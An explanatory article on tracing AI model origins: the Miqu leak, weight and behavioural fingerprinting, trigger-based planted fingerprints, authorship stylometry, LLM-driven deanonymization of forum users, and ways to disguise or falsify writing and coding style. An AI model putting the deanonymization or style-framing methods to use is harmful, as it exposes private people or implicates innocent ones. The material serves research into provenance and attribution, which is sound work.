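# Establishing where an AI model came from: authorship attribution, model fingerprinting and proof of prior possession

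## What a claim about a model's origin asserts, and what can count as evidence

Model provenance is the history of an AI model, including who made it, what they made it from and who has held it since. Disputes about provenance arise because a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, costs a great deal to train and almost nothing to copy. Training produces the model's weights, usually billions of numbers, and anyone with the file that stores them can run the model, alter it and publish it under a new name. A company can also offer a model through a web service that shows outsiders only its replies. Researchers have developed several ways to trace a model's provenance, including comparing weights statistically, studying writing style and checking dated cryptographic records.

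A leak in January 2024 raised most of the questions at once. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* reports that a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model labelled miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, on or about January 28. Someone posted a link on the anonymous forum 4chan the same day. The model did strikingly well on benchmarks, and users began to suspect that it came from Mistral, an AI company in Paris. The upload specified the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and the name might stand for "Mistral quantized". Dataconomy's *Mistral Medium leak reveals Miqu 70b* (2024) reproduces a January 30 post whose writer had found that the model's replies matched those of Mistral-Medium, Mistral's best model at the time, which the company had not released for download. The writer argued that a prankster might have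 taught a model the answers to standard puzzles, but would hardly have tuned it to phrase its answers in Russian exactly as Mistral-Medium did.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, replied on X on January 31 that an employee of an early customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model" that Mistral had trained. He said Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, and had finished that training on the day it released Mistral 7B. Mensch proposed an edit to the leaked model's repository but did not ask for a takedown. The proposal, titled *Might consider attribution*, is still on Hugging Face.

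Users had claimed that Miqu was Mistral-Medium, but Mensch confirmed only that it was an old Mistral model. Even after his statement, the newsletter *AI 49 bioweapon testing begins* put the chance that the leak was Mistral-Medium at 89%. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Miqu beat Mistral-Medium in some tests, which would be odd if the two were the same model, though informal tests are noisy.

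### Five claims

"Miqu is Mistral's" can mean at least five things:

1. Identity: this file is the same as that file.
2. Derivation: these weights started out as those weights, and someone then changed them.
3. Distillation: this model learned from that model's outputs.
4. Authorship: this person or group made the model, or released it.
5. Priority: this party had the model before a given date, or before a rival did.

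The leak shows that one of these claims can be true when another is false. The Hugging Face page for *miqu-1-70b* lists three files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. No two are identical, but all three are versions of one model derived from Llama 2. Authorship is split between Meta, which trained the starting weights, Mistral, which retrained them, and Miqu Dev, who released the result. The customer had a copy before the public did, and could in principle have proved this without having made anything. If two companies hold byte-identical files, identity is certain, but the files alone don't show which company copied the other, or whether both copied a third.

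Distillation was a plausible alternative to the users' theory. Someone outside Mistral who trained Llama 2 on many of Mistral-Medium's replies might also have produced a model that phrased things as Mistral-Medium did, perhaps even in Russian, without using any of Mistral's weights.

NVIDIA's Nemotron models are a documented case of the same separation. Some started from the weights of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and others from Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's own models. NVIDIA also reports using Qwen models to generate training text. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked up each Nemotron model's nearest neighbours in two catalogues, one built on similarity of weights and the other on similarity of behaviour, and counted how many of those neighbours were Qwen models.

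| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The models with NVIDIA's own weights are at the catalogue average when compared by weights and above it when compared by behaviour, roughly as one would expect if they had been shaped by text written by Qwen but contained no Qwen weights. This is only a hint, because the group has nine models in one catalogue and ten in the other, and Chang and colleagues point out that shared data, architectures or tokenizers can also produce similarity. Similarity also doesn't show which model is the parent and which is the child, so they took that information from release documents. They differ from the list above in counting formal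 distillation as a provenance link but not mere training on another model's text.

### How one model becomes another

A model's architecture is the number of layers of computation it has, how wide they are and how they connect. Its weights are the numbers those layers use to compute. The model also comes with a tokenizer, a fixed table used to split text into fragments called tokens and give each a number, because the model takes in and puts out only numbers. Most later changes to a model do not change its architecture or tokenizer.

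Fine-tuning continues the training on new material, usually far less than the original training used. It can change every weight, but typically by small amounts. When the amount of new material approaches that of the original, practitioners call the process continued pretraining, and the weights can change much more. Readers of *AI 49 bioweapon testing begins* inferred from Mensch's wording that Miqu was a product of continued pretraining.

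Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits. Miqu's 69 billion weights would take up about 138 gigabytes at the common 16 bits each; the largest leaked file, nominally at 5 bits, is about a third of that size. Quantization preserves the number and order of the weights and their approximate values, but the lost precision can't be recovered. A user called 152334H converted the 5-bit file to 16 bits and, on the Hugging Face page *added NOMERGE license*, compared the two versions' replies to one request, with both set to always choose the most probable next token. The replies were identical for 22 words and then differed. A tiny numerical difference, from the conversion or from the software, is enough to change which word is chosen when two are almost equally probable, and every later word depends on the ones before it.

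Pruning sets individual weights to zero or removes whole rows or layers of them. The remaining weights keep their values unless someone retrains the model afterwards, but removing rows or layers changes the architecture.

Two or more models can be merged by averaging their weights, which mixes their values, or by stacking their layers. The recipe published in Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF* alternates blocks of about fifteen layers from Miqu with blocks from another 70-billion-weight model, so each layer is kept intact in a new position. A merged model has more than one parent, so the question "which model is this derived from?" has no single answer.

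Distillation transfers only patterns in how the teacher responds, not its weights, so the student can have its own architecture, tokenizer and initial weights.

A model can go through several of these changes in succession. Mistral retrained a model of Meta's, Miqu Dev leaked the result, and 152334H converted the leaked model. Hugging Face's *Senku 70B Full GGUF* describes a fine-tune of that conversion. The conversion's own page lists 25 fine-tunes, 50 merges and 14 quantizations made from it, although 152334H had attached a licence that forbids merging. Open-weight models often pass through many such stages, across several jurisdictions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that this makes it harder to say who is accountable when a model does harm.

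Models can also resemble each other without being related by descent. Cisco's published standard for provenance claims lists several coincidences that do not amount to derivation: two teams arriving at similar architectures, models that happen to have the same dimensions, a shared vocabulary, a shared training objective, and independent training runs that used the same random seed. Tokenizers are especially easy to borrow, so finding Mistral's tokenizer in an unknown model would be a reason to look further but only weak evidence that the model was derived from one of Mistral's.

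### What an examiner can see

The evidence an examiner can gather depends on their access to the suspect model, whose origin is in question, and to the reference model, a known model they compare it with.

An examiner can learn the most from the full weights, by comparing them directly and by running the model to obtain everything that lesser access would give. Some services return token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigned to the leading candidates for the next token. These carry much more information than the chosen token alone. Many services return only text. Each reply is one draw from the probabilities, so repeating a request may produce different wording. The operator may also have placed standing instructions before the user's question or connected a search system that feeds documents to the model, and either will change the replies without changing the weights.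 With a stray text sample, such as an essay or a program of unknown origin, the examiner cannot choose the question or ask another, and a person may have edited the text.

In the literature, white-box access means having the model's weights, and black-box access means only being able to send inputs and read outputs. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a grey-box level for limited access to the model's internals.

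Investigators often have more access to one model than to the other, and the less accessible model limits what they can compare. In the Miqu affair, anyone could download Miqu and compare its weights with those of Llama 2, which were also public. But outsiders could get only text replies from Mistral-Medium, so they could compare only its phrasing with Miqu's. Mistral had the weights of both Miqu and Mistral-Medium and knew about the watermark.

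### Fingerprints and watermarks

Mensch did not explain what the watermark was, and the word has more than one meaning. Some developers train a model to give a fixed reply to a secret trigger so that they can recognise it later. Liu and colleagues observe that one paper calls this "instructional fingerprinting" and another "backdoor watermarking". They propose keeping "fingerprint" for features a model has anyway and "watermark" for signals that someone has put in. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had already reclassified planted "fingerprints" as watermarks in a footnote to *SoK*, their survey and benchmark of fingerprinting methods. Many papers use the terms differently, and "watermark" is also the usual name for a statistical pattern in generated text, which marks the text rather than the model.

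In what follows, a natural fingerprint is a distinguishing feature of a model that nobody put there. A planted fingerprint is a secret response or pattern that the owner has trained into the model, whatever a given paper calls it. A text watermark is a pattern in the model's output. A derived model is one whose weights began as another model's weights, which excludes distilled models.

### How much a match is worth

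The false positive rate of a test is the share of unrelated models that it wrongly calls a match. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a formal hypothesis test to judge whether a suspect model derives from an alleged parent. The test calculates how likely the suspect would be to be at least as close to the parent as observed, if it were no closer than an unrelated model would be. A very low probability is evidence of derivation, but it is not the probability that the accusation is false, which also depends on what else is known.

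The likelihood ratio connects the two. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, and by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The size of the likelihood ratio depends on which alternative is in the denominator. If a prankster had tuned a model on puzzle answers, identical phrasing in Russian would have been very unlikely, so the ratio was large against that alternative. It was much smaller against the alternative that someone had distilled Mistral-Medium, because distillation might produce the same phrasing.

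If a test has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and never misses a derived model, a match has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. In a repository of 2 million models, 100 of which derive from the reference model, the test would flag those 100 and about 2,000 unrelated ones, so a flagged model would have just under a 5% chance of being derived. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* gives a current total of over 3 million models, which would mean some 3,000 false matches. If the same test matched a single suspect that other evidence had already given a 1 in 10 chance of being derived, the odds would go from 9 to 1 against to about 111 to 1 in favour, a probability of 99%.

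The second figure holds only if the earlier suspicion rested on something the test does not measure. An investigator who scans the repository and then names the closest match as the suspect is still in the first situation. So is one who suspects a model because of its phrasing and then tries to confirm the suspicion with a test of phrasing.

The same problem arises when one suspect model has many candidate parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for naming a single candidate. Its own method returns a set of candidates while controlling the overall error rate. With two true relatives among 50 candidates and an error level of 5%, the set contained both relatives 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 members.

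A scan of millions of models would need a false positive rate far below 1 in 1,000, and published tests are too small to establish even that rate. *Stemma* (2026), a method for black-box access, reports its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate because false accusations can have legal and reputational consequences. Its benchmark has 672 unrelated pairs, including deliberately hard ones with similar architectures and training recipes, but a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce less than one false match among them on average. Cisco's open-source toolkit for comparing models misjudged four of 111 pairs, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). The precision and recall given there imply that one of the four was a false match, among about 55 unrelated pairs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below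 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 10. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is under 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 independent unrelated pairs with no false matches.

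## Identifying a human author from the style of writing or code

Arthur Mensch blamed the Miqu leak on an employee of an early customer but did not name anyone. An investigator without access to the customer's records would have to start from whatever the leaker wrote: forum posts, the page describing the upload (called a model card or README), and any code that came with the weights. Stylometry, the statistical study of style, is the usual way to infer who wrote such material.

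At best, stylometry identifies the person who wrote the words. A leaker can paste in instructions that someone else wrote, and the staff who write a company's model card may have had no part in training the model. A stylometric match is also not evidence of where the weights came from.

### What to count

A stylometric method first turns each text into a list of numbers, called features. Some of the oldest and most useful features are the frequencies of function words, such as "the", "of", "but" and "upon", which connect other words and have little meaning of their own. Everyone needs them whatever the subject, and few people notice how often they use each one. In *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of "since" and "because", which are nearly interchangeable but used in different proportions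 by different people. One bit of information is enough to halve a list of equally likely candidates, and such a pair typically provides less than that. Picking one person out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so most methods combine hundreds of features.

Many methods also count short sequences of characters, including letters, spaces and punctuation marks. These counts capture word endings, spelling habits and punctuation without needing a dictionary. Syntactic features describe grammar, such as the share of pronouns or the way clauses nest. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) used 557 features, 403 of them function words. The rest included letter frequencies, common pairs and triples of characters, parts of speech and punctuation.

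Topic words often mislead because people who write about the same subject share them. A leaker's note about quantization will share words like "bits" and "weights" with the writings of every engineer who works on quantization. If an investigator has technical notes from one suspect and holiday emails from another, a method that counts topic words will pick the first suspect, whoever wrote the note. Counting character sequences can cause the same problem, because topic words contain sequences such as "quan". Topic can also inflate a method's test score. If each author's known and "anonymous" texts are about the same subject, the method can score well just by recognising the subject.

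### Two candidates

The Federalist Papers are 85 essays published under a shared pseudonym in 1787 and 1788 to urge New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians long disputed whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote twelve of them. In the early 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace looked for differences between the two men's styles in essays whose authors were known. Both men averaged about 35 words per sentence, so the statisticians counted function words instead. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison only about 0.2 times.

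A single word can be strong evidence of authorship. Suppose each writer uses "upon" at random at his usual rate. A 2,000-word essay by Hamilton would then contain six on average, and the probability that it contained none would be e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. For Madison the average would be 0.4 and the probability of none about 67%. An essay without a single "upon" would therefore favour Madison by a likelihood ratio of about 270. Real writers are less regular than this, and Mosteller and Wallace also used a model that allowed for more variation, which makes such ratios smaller. They combined the evidence from about thirty words and concluded that Madison had written all twelve essays.

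They had unusually good material because there were only two serious candidates, and both had left plenty of undisputed prose on the same subject, in the same form and from the same years. Someone investigating a model leak is unlikely to have any of these advantages.

### Burrows's Delta

The literary scholar John Burrows introduced Delta in 2002 as a way to compare a disputed text with any number of candidates. It has four steps:

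1. Find the most frequent words in a collection of texts by all the candidates. Burrows used as many as 150, and most of them are function words.
2. Calculate how often each word occurs in each text, then the mean and standard deviation of those rates across the collection.
3. Convert every rate into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the mean.
4. For each candidate, take the absolute difference between their z-score and the disputed text's z-score for each word, and average these differences.

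In symbols, for n words:

Delta = (1/n) × Σ |z(disputed text) − z(candidate)|

The candidate with the smallest Delta is the closest match. Here is an invented example with four words and two candidates, A and B. Rates are per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Mean | Standard deviation | Leaker's note | A | B | Difference from A | Difference from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
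| the | 60 | 8 | 52 (−1.0) | 56 (−0.5) | 68 (+1.0) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| and | 28 | 5 | 33 (+1.0) | 24 (−0.8) | 30 (+0.4) | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| but | 5 | 1 | 6.4 (+1.4) | 6.1 (+1.1) | 4.5 (−0.5) | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| while | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 (−1.5) | 0.4 (−1.0) | 1.2 (+1.0) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Delta | | | | | | 0.78 | 1.75 |

The note is closer to A overall, although its rate of "and" is closer to B's. The third step keeps common words from outweighing the rest. The note and B differ by 16 uses per thousand words for "the" and by only one for "while", but the difference for "while" is more unusual relative to how much writers normally vary in using each word.

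The example also shows why short texts are hard to attribute. In a 300-word README, a writer who uses "while" at the average rate would use it 0.24 times on average, so usually not at all. A single use would put the rate at 3.3 per thousand words, more than six standard deviations above the mean. Stamatatos's (2009) survey of authorship attribution lists the amount of text among the main influences on accuracy, along with the number of candidates and how evenly the known texts are spread among them.

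### When the author may not be on the list

Delta always produces a closest candidate, which is fine when the list is closed, meaning one of the candidates must have written the text. In most leaks the list is open, and the real author may not be on it. If neither A nor B wrote the note, A is still the closest match, and an investigator can't detect the mistake from the score of 0.78 alone, because what counts as a small Delta depends on the length and type of the texts.

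Authorship verification deals with this by asking whether one particular person wrote the text, or whether two texts have the same author. Moshe Koppel and Yaron Winter published the best-known method, called "impostors", in 2014. An investigator who has the leaker's note and a sample of one suspect's writing collects texts of the same kind by other people, the impostors. The investigator then checks whether the note is closer to the suspect's sample than to any impostor's text, using only a random subset of the features, say half. This is repeated perhaps a hundred times with a new subset each time, and the score is the share of rounds in which the suspect's sample is closest. Koppel and Winter also checked whether the suspect's sample was closer to the note than to impostors for the note, and averaged the two scores. If the average is above a threshold, set in advance on pairs of texts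 whose authors are known, the method attributes both texts to the same person.

The method uses random subsets because two texts by one person tend to be alike in many small ways, so a suspect who wrote the note should keep winning whichever features are left out. A resemblance that comes from two or three features will disappear in many of the rounds. With 24 impostors, a suspect who was no more similar to the note than anyone else would win about one round in 25, so a score of 70% would be striking. But it would not mean a 70% probability that the suspect wrote the note, and the hundred rounds are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence, because they all use the same texts.

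The choice of impostors, the other writers whose samples are compared with the suspect's, can decide the result. If the leaked note is about quantization, an engineer's sample will almost always match it more closely than novelists' samples do. Better impostors would be people who write model cards on the same subject and share the suspect's first language. Even then, someone outside the set might write more like the leaker than the suspect does.

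In 2013, the *Sunday Times* received a tip that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel by the unknown Robert Galbraith. Patrick Juola, a computer scientist, compared the book with one of Rowling's novels and with novels by three other British crime writers. He ran separate tests on word lengths, the hundred most common words, four-character sequences and pairs of adjacent words. Rowling was the most consistent match, and she soon admitted that she had written it. With only three other writers in the comparison, the style evidence alone could not rule out a crime writer whom Juola had not included. The tip mattered because it had already made Rowling a likely candidate and did not depend on her style. Juola also had a whole novel to work with.

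Verification can also link anonymous texts to each other when there is no suspect. Brennan and colleagues quote Daniel Domscheit-Berg, a former WikiLeaks spokesman, who wrote that such an analysis would have shown that the same two people wrote all of the project's press releases, summaries and correspondence. Investigators might be able to run the same check on a set of accounts that all vouch for a leaked model.

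### A hundred thousand bloggers

Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, raised the number of candidate authors to 100,000. As Narayanan describes it, they removed three posts at a time from a blog, treated them as anonymous and ranked all the blogs by how likely each was to be the source. They used about 1,200 features, and the only word-based ones were function words, so that subject matter would not help identify the author.

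The top guess was right 20% of the time, against 0.001% for random guessing, and the right blog was among the top 20 guesses 35% of the time. With 40 to 50 known posts by an author instead of the average 20, the top guess was right 30 to 35% of the time. When the method was set to give no answer if its confidence was low, over 80% of the names it gave were right (its precision), but the share of all authors it correctly identified (its recall) fell by half to about 10%.

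These figures are for posts taken from the same blog as the known writing. The researchers also used Google profiles that listed more than one blog to find about 2,000 pairs of blogs by the same person, and tried to match one blog in each pair to the other. Accuracy fell to about 12%. When the method answered only if it was confident, just over half of its answers were correct. This test is closer to a leak investigation, where the investigator may have a suspect's work emails and the leaker's forum posts. It is still easier in one respect, because every anonymous blog had a match in the collection.

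A ranking like this can still be useful as a shortlist. Narayanan expected investigators to start with it and then check subject matter, location or login times by other means.

### Programmers

Code allows less freedom than prose, but programmers can still write the same program in many ways. In *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015) used three groups of features: layout (such as tabs and blank lines), the words in the code (such as variable names) and syntax. To capture syntax, they converted each program into a tree that shows how its parts fit together. For example, a condition sits below the "if" statement it belongs to. These trees record habits such as deep nesting, and they don't change when someone renames a variable or reformats the file.

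The programs came from Google Code Jam, a competition in which everyone solves the same problems, so topic was well controlled. The method was trained on eight solutions from each of 250 programmers, with an average of 70 lines per solution. It then identified the author of a ninth solution, to a problem not in the training data, with 95% accuracy. With 1,600 programmers, whose solutions came from several years of the competition, accuracy was 93%. In a test with 62 programmers, syntactic features alone gave 96% accuracy, and the other features alone gave 89%.

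The results for open lists need more careful reading. In one test, the method had learned the styles of 30 programmers and then received 420 files by other people. It rejected all of them, but only because the researchers ignored any match with confidence below 15%, and the highest confidence for an outsider was 14.7%. In another test, the method had to decide whether a particular programmer had written a file. It recognised every file the programmer had written, but it also attributed to them about 18% of the files by a programmer it had not seen before. A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 5.6. If other evidence had given a suspect a 10% chance of being the author, a match would raise it to 38%.

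Code that comes with a model is also harder to attribute than competition code. Much of it is Python, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' method, using only syntax, correctly attributed 54% of files from 229 Python programmers. Model code often has several authors, and people copy large parts of it from published examples. The researchers did not test code by several authors or code written to a project's style rules.

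### Investigation by language model

Language models can investigate an anonymous account as a human would, by noting what the person reveals, searching for people who fit and comparing the details. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using people whose accounts on the technology forum Hacker News linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right Hacker News accounts among about 89,000.

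The system used a language model to summarise what each account revealed about its owner. It converted the summaries into lists of numbers, with similar meanings giving similar numbers, and used these to find the 100 closest accounts for each LinkedIn profile. One model then chose the best candidate, and a stronger model checked the match and gave a confidence score. At 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. Without the last two steps it found 4.4%, and an older method that compared attributes such as employers, cities and schools found 0.1%.

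Lermen and colleagues point out that their system relies mainly on similarity of subject, which work on authorship treats as something to control for, so it is not stylometry in the usual sense. This can help an investigator, because a leaker who mentions a former job, a conference and an unusual graphics card narrows the field in a way that counting function words could not. But a leaker can also plant false details, which is easier than changing one's grammar.

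The people in this experiment had linked their accounts openly, so they had probably been less careful than someone who wanted to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may inflate recall. Every profile also had a match in the collection. They give a formula for what happens when some do not:

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a match in the collection. Of those people, the system matches a share T to the correct account and a share W to the wrong one. F is the share of people without a match for whom the system names someone anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that T is 45%, W is 0.5% and F is 1%. Precision is then 99% if everyone has a match, 83% if one person in ten does, and 31% if one in a hundred does.

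They also estimated, from data on Reddit users, that a version of the system could find about 9% of the people who had a match, at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had one. That would require F to be about one in a million. They tested it on only 5,000 Reddit users without a match, so the estimate must rest on seeing no false matches among them at the chosen threshold. Seeing no false matches in 5,000 is also compatible with an F of 0.06%, which would put precision under 2%.

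### Disguise

Most of these experiments used people who were not trying to hide their identity. Brennan and colleagues asked 45 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs, to disguise their writing style. Each supplied at least 6,500 words of their existing formal writing. They then wrote a 500-word description of their neighbourhood in a disguised style, and an account of their day in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy. None had special training, and the task took about an hour.

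The disguise reduced the accuracy of two of the three attribution methods to that of random guessing, and the third, which used the 557 features, did only somewhat better. When the researchers added McCarthy to the list of candidates, the methods attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him. The method with 557 features was about half as likely as the others to make this error.

Wang, Juola and Riddell (2022), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, got similar results from the original data but found a flaw in the design. Brennan and colleagues had measured normal accuracy on the writers' existing essays, which often shared topics, and compared it with accuracy on the new passages, which were about something else. No group wrote on the new topic without disguise. Wang and colleagues recruited new writers and randomly assigned them to write normally, disguise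 their style or imitate McCarthy, all on the same topic. With ten candidates, accuracy was about 40% for normal writing and 20% for either kind of disguise, compared with 10% for guessing. Each group had only 17 to 27 writers.

Disguise works, but less well than the first experiment suggested. The 40% accuracy is at least as important for investigating a leak. It applies to 500 words on a new topic by someone who is not disguising their style, with only ten candidates, one of whom is certainly the author.

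Disguising code can be much more effective. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that a commercial tool for making code unreadable hardly affected their method, because it left the syntax alone. A more drastic tool lowered accuracy among 20 programmers from 96% to 67%, but the resulting programs were unreadable and ran nine times slower. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) instead made small changes that kept the code readable and its output the same, such as replacing one kind of loop with another. They chose the changes automatically, using the scores that an attribution method returned.

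In their test with 204 programmers, this reduced the accuracy of two leading methods from over 88% to 1%, usually by changing fewer than five lines. They also made one programmer's code look like another's in 77% of attempts against one method and 81% against the other. When they had to practise on a substitute for the real method, they still succeeded 52% of the time. Fifteen students and professionals who tried to tell altered files from originals were right 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A match in coding style is therefore weak evidence if somebody had a reason to frame the suspect and could get samples of the suspect's code, which are public for many programmers.

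### Rewriting by machine

Translation software can also disguise prose. Brennan and colleagues translated passages into German or Japanese and back, and found that this often damaged the meaning without hiding the author well. Wang and colleagues tried the same method with a newer, neural-network version of Google Translate, and found that it reduced the accuracy of attribution about as much as imitation did. Some habits survived, such as one writer's misspelling "optomistic" in the passage translated through German.

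A language model asked to rewrite a note would probably correct the misspelling too. It can also replace the sentence structure, the punctuation and most of the function words, which leaves little for stylometry to measure. The facts are harder to remove. In another experiment by Lermen and colleagues, an AI agent with web search tried to identify 338 Hacker News users. It saw only summaries written by a language model, which left out names and other direct identifiers and kept little of the users' own phrasing. The agent identified 67% of the users, with 90% precision, for $1 to $4 per person. Lermen and colleagues also cite research showing that language models can anonymise text while keeping it useful, and other research showing that contextual details still identify people.

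The same thing happens when someone asks an AI model to draft a README, even if they aren't trying to hide. The sentence lengths, connecting words and headings come from the model, while the human contributes the facts, the request and perhaps a few corrections. An investigator might be able to recognise which AI model wrote the text, but many people use the same model, so this would do little to identify who published it. Similarly, a model that writes a whole function also determines its variable names, loops and nesting.

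AI drafting can also produce false matches. If a suspect's known writing and the leaker's note both came from the same assistant, they will resemble each other even if different people were behind them. Using impostors who wrote their own text would make the problem worse, since the suspect's writing would easily be the closest match to the note. The investigator would need impostors who had used the same assistant, or samples of the suspect's writing from before they started using one. Text people still tend to write themselves, such as hurried replies to other users, may be more informative than the polished README.

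### What is left to find

Long samples make attribution easier, because rare habits have more chances to appear and a disguised style is harder to keep up. Brennan and colleagues mention the blog "Gay Girl in Damascus", whose American author posed as a Syrian woman. Ordinary forensic work exposed him, but stylometry also showed a strong similarity between the blog and his other writing.

Disguising a writing style can leave traces. The people in Brennan and colleagues' experiment tended to use shorter words and sentences, both when hiding their style and when imitating McCarthy. Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt used such patterns in *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online* (2012) to separate disguised from normal writing with 96.6% accuracy. That figure may be too high for the reason Wang and colleagues identified, since the disguised passages in the corpus of 45 writers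 were also on different topics from the normal ones. Detecting a disguise also does not identify the writer, and many people who post about leaked models have reasons to stay anonymous without being the leaker.

Habits outside the text are often more useful. An uploader may name files in an unusual way, use an old version of some tool or post at hours that suit one time zone. These traces remain even if the uploader rewrites the README. An investigator with legal powers can also compare the times of posts with login records.

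### In court

Courts have been wary of stylometry, partly because of an early failure. In the 1990s, lawyers in England used a technique called cusum, often to argue that the police had tampered with a confession. Cusum plots how sentence length varies through a text alongside another habit, such as the use of short words, and a gap between the two lines is supposed to indicate a second author. Critics attacked its accuracy, and it failed a test on live British television. Brennan and colleagues note that later versions were more accurate, but that accuracy remained one of the field's main problems.

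In the United States, federal judges decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*, they consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has a known error rate and whether other experts accept it. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal court in New Jersey let an FBI agent point out similarities between disputed letters and the defendant's known writing, but did not let him say that the defendant had written them. The agent had compared the texts by eye, and his method had no measured error rate.

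Similarities in style can help justify a search even when they are too weak to prove authorship. In 1996 the FBI used similarities between the Unabomber's manifesto and Theodore Kaczynski's letters and essays to help obtain a warrant for his cabin, where agents found bombs and drafts of the manifesto. A company that suspects an employee of leaking a model could likewise use stylometry to decide whose access logs to examine first. To present the match itself as proof, the company would need an error rate for texts like the one in dispute. The experiments on novels, blogs and competition code do not provide one for a 300-word README that an AI model may have drafted.

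## Recognising which AI model wrote a text

If an AI model drafted the leaker's README, an investigator can still ask which model it was. The same question comes up when someone posts a few replies and says they came from an unreleased model. In both cases the investigator has only the text and can't query the model.

Detecting AI writing relies on habits that AI models share, whereas identifying which model wrote a text requires habits that differ between models. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) tested a detector that compares a text with 100 samples of AI writing. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random AI text above a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5. On texts by Qwen3-14B, the detector scored 0.92 with samples from Qwen3-14B itself and 0.88 with samples from Mistral-Nemo, a model from a different company.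 Because it works almost as well with the wrong model's samples, the detector is of little use for telling models apart.

Current chatbots are also better at recognising AI text than at identifying which company's model wrote it. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed models one text at a time and asked about its origin. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both told AI prose from human prose with about 93% accuracy. When they had to name the company whose model had written an AI text, Opus 5.5 was right 50% of the time and Sol 23%.

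### Training a classifier

Researchers usually attribute a text by training a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, with one category for each candidate model. They send the same requests to every candidate to control for topic, label each reply with the model that wrote it, train the classifier on most of the replies and test it on the rest.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a classifier could tell which of five 2024 chat models wrote a text: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. The researchers collected 11,000 replies from each model and kept 1,000 of them for testing. Their classifier, a fine-tuned language model, identified the right model for 97.1% of the test replies, compared with 20% for guessing. A much simpler classifier that only counted words and pairs of words reached 85.5%.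 It relied mostly on unremarkable phrases, such as "certainly" and "overall" for GPT-4o and "according to" and "based on" for Claude.

To find out where these habits lie, Sun and colleagues altered the replies in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy among the five chat models |
|---|---|
| Original replies | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
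| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the words masked | 73.1% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Shuffling the words destroys the grammar but leaves the word counts intact, so word choice alone can account for most of the accuracy. Paraphrasing and translation replace the words but keep the content, so the accuracy that remains suggests that models also differ in which points they make and how they arrange them. Summarising removes much of this difference. These figures are for an investigator who knows how the text was altered and can train a classifier on text altered in the same way.

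Models also have distinctive coding styles. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) attributed C programs to their source models with up to 95.4% accuracy. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) also found consistent differences in code by four models in four programming languages. It separated features that reflect the source model from features that any model's code might have. As with human programmers, the mixed code in a leaked model's repository is probably harder to attribute.

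### Why models differ

A language model writes one token at a time, and usually several tokens would fit. If one model is slightly more likely than another to choose "however", nobody could notice the difference in a single paragraph, but a classifier can learn it from thousands of replies.

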